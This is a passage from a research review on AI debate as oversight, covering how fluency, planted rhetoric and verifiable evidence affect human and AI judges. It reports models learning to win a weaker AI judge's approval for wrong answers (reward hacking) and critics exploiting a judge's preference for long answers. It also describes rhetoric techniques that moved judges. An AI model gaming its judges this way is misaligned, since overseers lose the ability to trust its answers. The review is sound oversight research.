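The money made people slower but not more accurate. They took an average of 4.2 seconds per answer when playing for €12, compared with 3.8 seconds without a bonus. In the €12 group, 52.1% of answers were correct, compared with 51.3% in the €6 group and 52.5% in the group without a bonus. The effect of repetition did not differ significantly between the groups. An exploratory comparison suggested that it was slightly smaller with money at stake (12.1 percentage points instead of 13.4), but this result became borderline when Speckmann and Unkelbach excluded two people who had answered "false" every time.

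The low accuracy helps to explain why the money had so little effect. The participants knew almost nothing about the statements, so they had little knowledge to draw on when they spent extra seconds thinking. Across all three groups, they called 59% of true statements and 55% of false ones true, a difference of 4 percentage points. Repetition raised the share of statements they called true by almost 13 points, from 51% to 63%. Repetition therefore dominated these verdicts in the sense used here, even when people had a financial reason to be right.

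*The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* found no greater benefit from motivation when people had relevant knowledge. Its 668 participants judged trivia claims that most people know to be false, some after receiving instructions meant to motivate them. Repetition made the claims seem more accurate with or without the instructions. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes another experiment, in which the psychologist Nadia Brashier's team offered participants a $1 bonus and kept reminding them about it. The bonus had no effect, and analytic thinkers did not respond to it any more than other people did.

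These bonuses were small, and a professional judge with an hour to spend could reread the objections or look up a fact, which a trivia participant cannot do. Payment could help if it made judges do these things.

### What a judge could do during the debate

Rating every claim changes what people do as they read, whereas a bonus may only make them try harder at what they were already doing. The experiments on accuracy focus therefore suggest giving judges a simple checklist. Each time a debater introduces a factual claim, the judge would record how likely it is to be true and why, and would see that record if the claim came up again. The judge could then tell whether their confidence had grown because of new evidence or only because the claim had become familiar.

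The experiments on accuracy focus, early warnings and detailed instructions used lists of separate claims or headlines, so these remedies have not been tested on judges reading connected arguments. Rating each claim would take time, and if Bell and colleagues are right about tags, a judge who records a guess before the opponent has replied may stick to it. The checklist would therefore need a step where the judge reconsiders each rating after reading the objection.

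## Experiments on human judges of AI debates

A few experiments have had people judge debates on questions whose answers the researchers knew. In one, the researchers deliberately added rhetoric to the arguments. In the others, they measured how far debate moves judges towards the correct answer.

### Planting rhetoric in detective stories

Liu and colleagues based their debates on four short mysteries. In one, a school's star quarterback disappears, and in another, a diamond necklace vanishes during a cocktail party. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, the one whom readers of the original puzzle had been most inclined to think guilty. Each debater spoke three times, first to set out facts that favoured its side, then to make its accusation, and finally to answer its opponent. Debaters could interpret the evidence in the story but not add to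 it.

Each story had one plain debate and sixteen altered ones, for a total of 68 debates. In an altered debate, one side used one of four techniques in its accusation and rebuttal. That side was right in half of the altered debates. The 369 participants each read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. They earned a small bonus if they were right.

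| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from its opening and weighed later evidence against it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used a faulty argument, such as distorting the opponent's claim before attacking it | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Restated ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
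| Length | Added a second reason and further facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Participants chose the first speaker's side 66.9% of the time when that side used the rhetoric, and 49.7% of the time when the other side did. The 8.6-point shift is half of that gap. In log-odds, the rhetoric added about 0.37 for the side that used it, close to the 0.4 assumed for fluency in the earlier worked examples. Only about 75 people judged each technique, so none of the four separate effects was statistically significant, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The study therefore shows that some of this rhetoric works, but not which techniques do.

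The plain debates don't fit this pattern well. Of their 72 judges, 70.8% chose the first speaker's side, a larger share than when that side had rhetoric. Liu and colleagues' statistical model, in which rhetoric helps both speakers equally, predicts 61%. The plain debates may have happened to attract judges who favoured the first speaker, or the rhetoric may have helped only the second speaker, but it is hard to tell with so few judges.

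Counts from the paper's appendix show that in the altered debates, the side with the rhetoric won 59% of the time, while the side accusing the real culprit won 52%. Rhetoric dominated these verdicts in the sense used here, because which side used it predicted the winner better than which side was right.

Judges may still have paid attention to the substance. Among those who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% for the quarterback story to 29% for a story about a missing briefcase. Choosing at random would have given 50%, so something about the briefcase case led people towards the innocent suspect. The truth had little effect on average because the arguments pointed to the culprit in some stories and away from the culprit in others. Liu and colleagues made this more likely by choosing the innocent suspects whom readers had found most suspicious.

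Four stories are also too few to show whether speaking order matters. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the quarterback and necklace stories, where that side always spoke first, may have been easier than the other two, where it always spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret the difference as an advantage of speaking first, because each order occurred in two of the four stories. An experimenter would have to run the same debate in both orders to separate these explanations.

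### What the rhetoric effect measures

The 8.6-point shift does not measure the effect of fluency. If anything, jargon and extra length make an argument harder to read. Both sides also had to write well, because an AI system scored every debate for qualities such as clarity and organisation, and Liu and colleagues regenerated any debate in which either side scored below 27 out of 30.

Two of the four techniques aren't presentation cues. The longer arguments contained an additional reason, which a judge may be right to count, and the fallacies changed the reasoning itself. Jargon is the clearest presentation cue, but its estimated effect of 7.2 points could easily be due to chance.

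Liu and colleagues also chose rhetoric that had already worked on AI judges. They showed each altered debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary jargon would affect a judge. It is better evidence about training, which also selects for arguments that win, although these debaters were instructed to use the techniques and had not learned them for themselves.

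The experiment also left out the opponent's main defence, which is to reply to the rewritten speeches. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but kept the other side's exactly as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent never pointed out distortions of its claims or put the jargon into plain English. In a real debate, the opponent would have a strong incentive to do both, and the shift might then be smaller.

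Judges could not reliably correct for this themselves. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who read an altered debate reported noticing biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who read an unaltered one. Only 88 of the 297 judges of altered debates correctly identified the side with the rhetoric. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges of altered debates. Spotting the rhetoric may have helped them resist it, or they may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. They identified the culprit about as often as the others did (52% against 51%). The rhetoric was on the true side half the time, so distrusting it could not reveal who was guilty.

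Judges who said they knew the technique used in their debate chose the side that used it as often as other judges did.

A concrete clue seems to have helped judges in the necklace story. The thief wore shoes with pointed heels, which leave deep marks in thick carpet, while the innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide a necklace. Of the judges who said they relied on physical evidence, 29 of 34 were right, compared with 4 of 16 who gave other reasons. But judges chose their own reasons, and in the quarterback story those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Across all four stories, judges who cited it also sided with the planted rhetoric about as often as everyone else. These results are a reason to test whether checkable evidence protects judges, but they don't show that it does.

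### Debates that moved judges towards the truth

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, including mirror life, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. For each debate they wrote a true statement and a plausible false one. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or only funded research into them and then gave up. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers asked them not to look anything up.

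In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 judges of AI debates. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer (11%) abandoned it. Among 80 judges who instead heard from a single AI consultant, switching rates were similar for those who began wrong (16 of 39, or 41%) and those who began right (18 of 41, or 44%). This group's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

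These results count against the idea that presentation outweighs truth when people lack expertise. If judges had followed whichever debater wrote better, and the two copies wrote equally well, the debates should have moved about as many people toward the wrong answer as toward the right one. The truth had some effect on judges who knew little about the subject and could not consult a reference book.

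In the debate about supersonic flight, the debater defending the false statement argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Its opponent pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Many people who know nothing about American aviation policy have heard of Concorde, so they can check this key point from memory once reminded of it. The judges may therefore have been better able to check claims than their initial accuracy suggests.

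The gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit of debate, because the judges in this group happened to start well below 50%. Carro and colleagues also collected verdicts from people who read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Combining the published figures for all 324 judges gives a gain of 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. The combined result is also more convincing because its final accuracy is clearly better than guessing, unlike the 57.6% from the first group of 92 judges.

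A final accuracy of 58.6% means that the right side won about 59% of the debates. In the detective debates, the side with planted rhetoric happened to win the same share. If both results applied to the same debates, truth and rhetoric would affect verdicts about equally. The comparison is rough because the materials were so different, but it suggests that a fairly small change in either could determine which dominates.

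The remaining 41% of verdicts were wrong. Some judges held on to mistaken general beliefs, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, debate raised accuracy among judges with such beliefs from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong answer. Others may have misunderstood the arguments, guessed, or preferred the better-written argument. Carro and colleagues cannot separate these causes because they neither varied nor measured how easy the arguments were to read.

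Fluency might also explain some of the correct verdicts. AI companies train models to be truthful, and Claude may write a better case when it defends something true. Carro and colleagues told the debaters to follow a consistent line of reasoning, partly because they worried that a model defending the false statement would otherwise drift towards its opponent's position. Debaters trained to win regardless of the truth might defend false statements more skilfully.

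### Juries

If different judges make different mistakes, several voting together should do better than one. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time after the debates, and accuracy reached 65.3% when the researchers gave more weight to confident judges.

The gain from majority voting is about what probability theory predicts. If each judge is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

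p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With p at 0.586, the sum is 0.63, close to the 62.5% that Carro and colleagues found.

By the same formula, a jury is less accurate than a single judge when the typical judge is right less than half the time. In the briefcase story, judges who explained their verdicts were right 29% of the time, and a majority of three such judges would be right only 20% of the time. If one side's case is easier for everyone to read, all the jurors lean the same way, so a jury would give little protection against fluency on close questions and would reduce accuracy whenever fluency pushed the typical judge below 50%.

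Weighting votes by confidence has a similar limitation. It worked on the scientific topics because confident judges were more often right. Among judges who read a debate in the main experiment or before a discussion, those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. But in the detective debates, judges who chose one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, so giving them more weight would not have helped.

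Discussion did not measurably improve the accuracy of judges' votes. In one experiment, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 62%. In another, each participant discussed the debate with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Claims on which judges already had opinions

Many more people have strong feelings about COVID-19 than about mirror life. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, and had them judge whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The AI debaters received relevant scientific sources and cited them, and judges could question either side.

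Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about 7 points for both groups. Accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges were right more than 60% of the time before hearing any arguments, so they already knew something about the subject. That makes this experiment less like the problem of superhuman claims than Carro and colleagues' experiment.

Even in consultancy, a consultant arguing against a judge's initial answer was more persuasive when it was right, changing the judge's mind 75% of the time, compared with 51% when it was wrong. The same model, GPT-4o, argued for both right and wrong answers, so judges were probably responding to more than its style. Still, wrong consultants persuaded judges to abandon about half of the correct answers they argued against. Adding an opponent made this less common. Among judges with mainstream views, 23% of consultancies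 ended with the judge abandoning a correct answer, compared with 9% of debates.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between how confident people were and whether they were right, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser. Someone who always reported 50% would score 0.25, so if we treat the judges' ratings as probabilities, their confidence after consultancy was less informative than that constant answer.

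### Quotations from a hidden text

The COVID-19 debaters cited their sources, but earlier experiments gave judges even firmer evidence. Many of these experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer such questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that when only the debaters could read the passage, debate between skilled people beat consultancy, but debate between copies of GPT-4 did not. Khan and colleagues got better results with AI debaters in 2024, when human judges were up to 88% accurate.

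In these later experiments, debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the passage. The judge then knows that the quoted words are in the text, however well or badly the debater writes. A dishonest debater can still quote selectively, but its opponent can reply by quoting the next sentence. Quotations thus serve much the same purpose as the single pixel that each debater could reveal in Irving and colleagues' photograph game.

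Khan and colleagues also found that debaters optimised to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. If persuasiveness had consisted mainly of polish, it should have helped both sides equally and left accuracy unchanged. When the text is hidden from judges but the quotations are genuine, finding the right passage is probably among the most persuasive things a debater can do, and this favours the debater arguing for the correct answer.

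It is less clear how far these results apply to superhuman claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. This suggests that the debaters helped judges partly by finding evidence for them, which is easier than helping them follow reasoning beyond their ability. A system with a new theory of protein folding may have no passage to quote that would settle the matter for a layperson.

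### AI judges

Training an AI system takes far more verdicts than people can provide, so a weaker AI model may often have to act as the judge. Results for AI judges are more mixed than those for people. Carro and colleagues gave several models the same debates about science and technology. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (p = 0.07), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The facts were probably already in most of these models' training data, so the models had less to learn from the debates than people did and were more likely to be confused by them.

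The researchers also told models to adopt true or false general beliefs before judging, to make them more like the human participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50% to 60%, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 51%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to a false belief may only be following its instructions.

AI juries brought little benefit. Votes by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were hardly more accurate than a coin toss, as one would expect from jurors with the same weaknesses. When the copies discussed a debate, outnumbered jurors gave in more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%). In panels of different models, outnumbered jurors gave in more often when they were wrong. The jurors in those panels also had invented personalities, so it is unclear whether the mix of models caused the reversal.

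Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. In their study, debate worked better than consultancy for every type of judge. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as people. It was right 78.5% of the time when it played the role of a particular participant and the debaters knew that participant's views.

Presentation may sway an AI judge more or less than it sways a person. A language model has no feeling of ease in the sense that psychologists mean. But researchers can test AI judges on tasks where a program can establish the right answer, and so study how a judge behaves when it could in principle check the arguments.

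Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge labels correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations of debater and judge, and had no detectable effect in the other two.

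Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the failures, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had heard only from the proposer, but in 16% to 31% when it had also heard from a critic. It summarised the critic's argument instead of testing it. In the three combinations where debate helped, judges still checked at least 91% of the time when a critic was present.

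This resembles knowledge neglect in people. A judge that can verify a claim is no safer than one that can't if an argument leads it to stop checking. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they have only five combinations and their checking rates come partly from samples of transcripts.

Training puts more pressure on the judge than a single debate does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a fixed, weaker AI judge. When the model only presented its solutions, it soon learned to win approval for wrong ones, and its accuracy began to fall. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a second copy of the model criticised each solution. The model's accuracy also peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%, and did not drop afterwards.

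However, debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning this way but left it less room to explain a subtle error. They expect that training by debate will lead debaters to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the debaters in some way.

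Presentation dominated verdicts more with the unrestricted critic than in any other of these experiments, even though the task was mathematics, where answers are definitely right or wrong. The researchers could check the solutions against a reference answer, but the judge didn't have it and could solve only about two thirds of the problems on its own. Checkable answers therefore limit the influence of presentation only if the judge itself can check them and does so.

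### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied both how fluent a case is and whether the judge can check it. Liu and colleagues varied the rhetoric but gave every judge the same access to the evidence. Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultancy but did not alter the writing. An experiment would need to vary both to test whether fluency has more effect on judges who cannot check the case.

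The detective stories would be a good starting point. Half of the judges could consult the full story while the other half read only the debate, as Liu and colleagues' participants did. In the quarterback story, the culprit is the quarterback's mother. She says his packed lunch was still on the kitchen counter that afternoon, but it was in his locker at school. Judges with the story can confirm both details, while the others have to rely on what the debaters tell them.

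An experimenter could vary fluency by showing participants some of one side's claims before the debate, mixed into a list of statements to rate for interest. Everyone would then read the same debate, so its content could not explain a difference in their judgments. Because repetition works partly through memory, a second version of the experiment should instead rewrite one side's speeches in simpler sentences, keeping the same facts, the same steps and about the same length. Other readers would confirm that the rewritten speeches were easier to read and that no evidence had changed.

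The more fluent side should be right in half of the debates. The experimenter could then compare how often the right side wins when it is more fluent with how often it wins when it is less fluent. The difference between the two win rates is the fluency gap.

Existing results suggest what the gap might look like. Suppose that judges who cannot check claims are right 59% of the time between equally fluent debaters, as in Carro and colleagues' larger group, and that judges who can check are right 88% of the time, as in Khan and colleagues' best result. Suppose also that fluency adds 0.4 to the log-odds that a judge picks the more fluent debater. Different theories of how knowledge and fluency combine then predict different gaps.

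| How fluency and checking combine | Fluency gap when judges cannot check | Fluency gap when judges can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judges ignore fluency once they can check | 19 points | 0 points |
| Fluency adds the same push to the log-odds | 19 points | 9 points |
| Judges sometimes follow fluency before they check | 19 points | 19 points |

The last row applies the fluency-first model to a choice between two debaters. In 19% of debates, judges pick the more fluent side without examining the arguments, so being able to check claims makes no difference there. This would be the worst outcome for debate.

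The experiment would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a 9-point gap at the usual 5% significance level would require about 470 verdicts from judges who can check claims. Distinguishing a 19-point gap from a 9-point gap would take about 1,900 verdicts across both groups, five times as many as Liu and colleagues collected.

These calculations assume that verdicts are independent, which they would not be if hundreds of people judged the same four stories. The experiment would need dozens of questions, each with the speaking order reversed for half of the judges. It should also let each debater respond to what its opponent wrote, since an opponent who can point out that a claim is being repeated and explain why it is false may be the most important protection a judge has.
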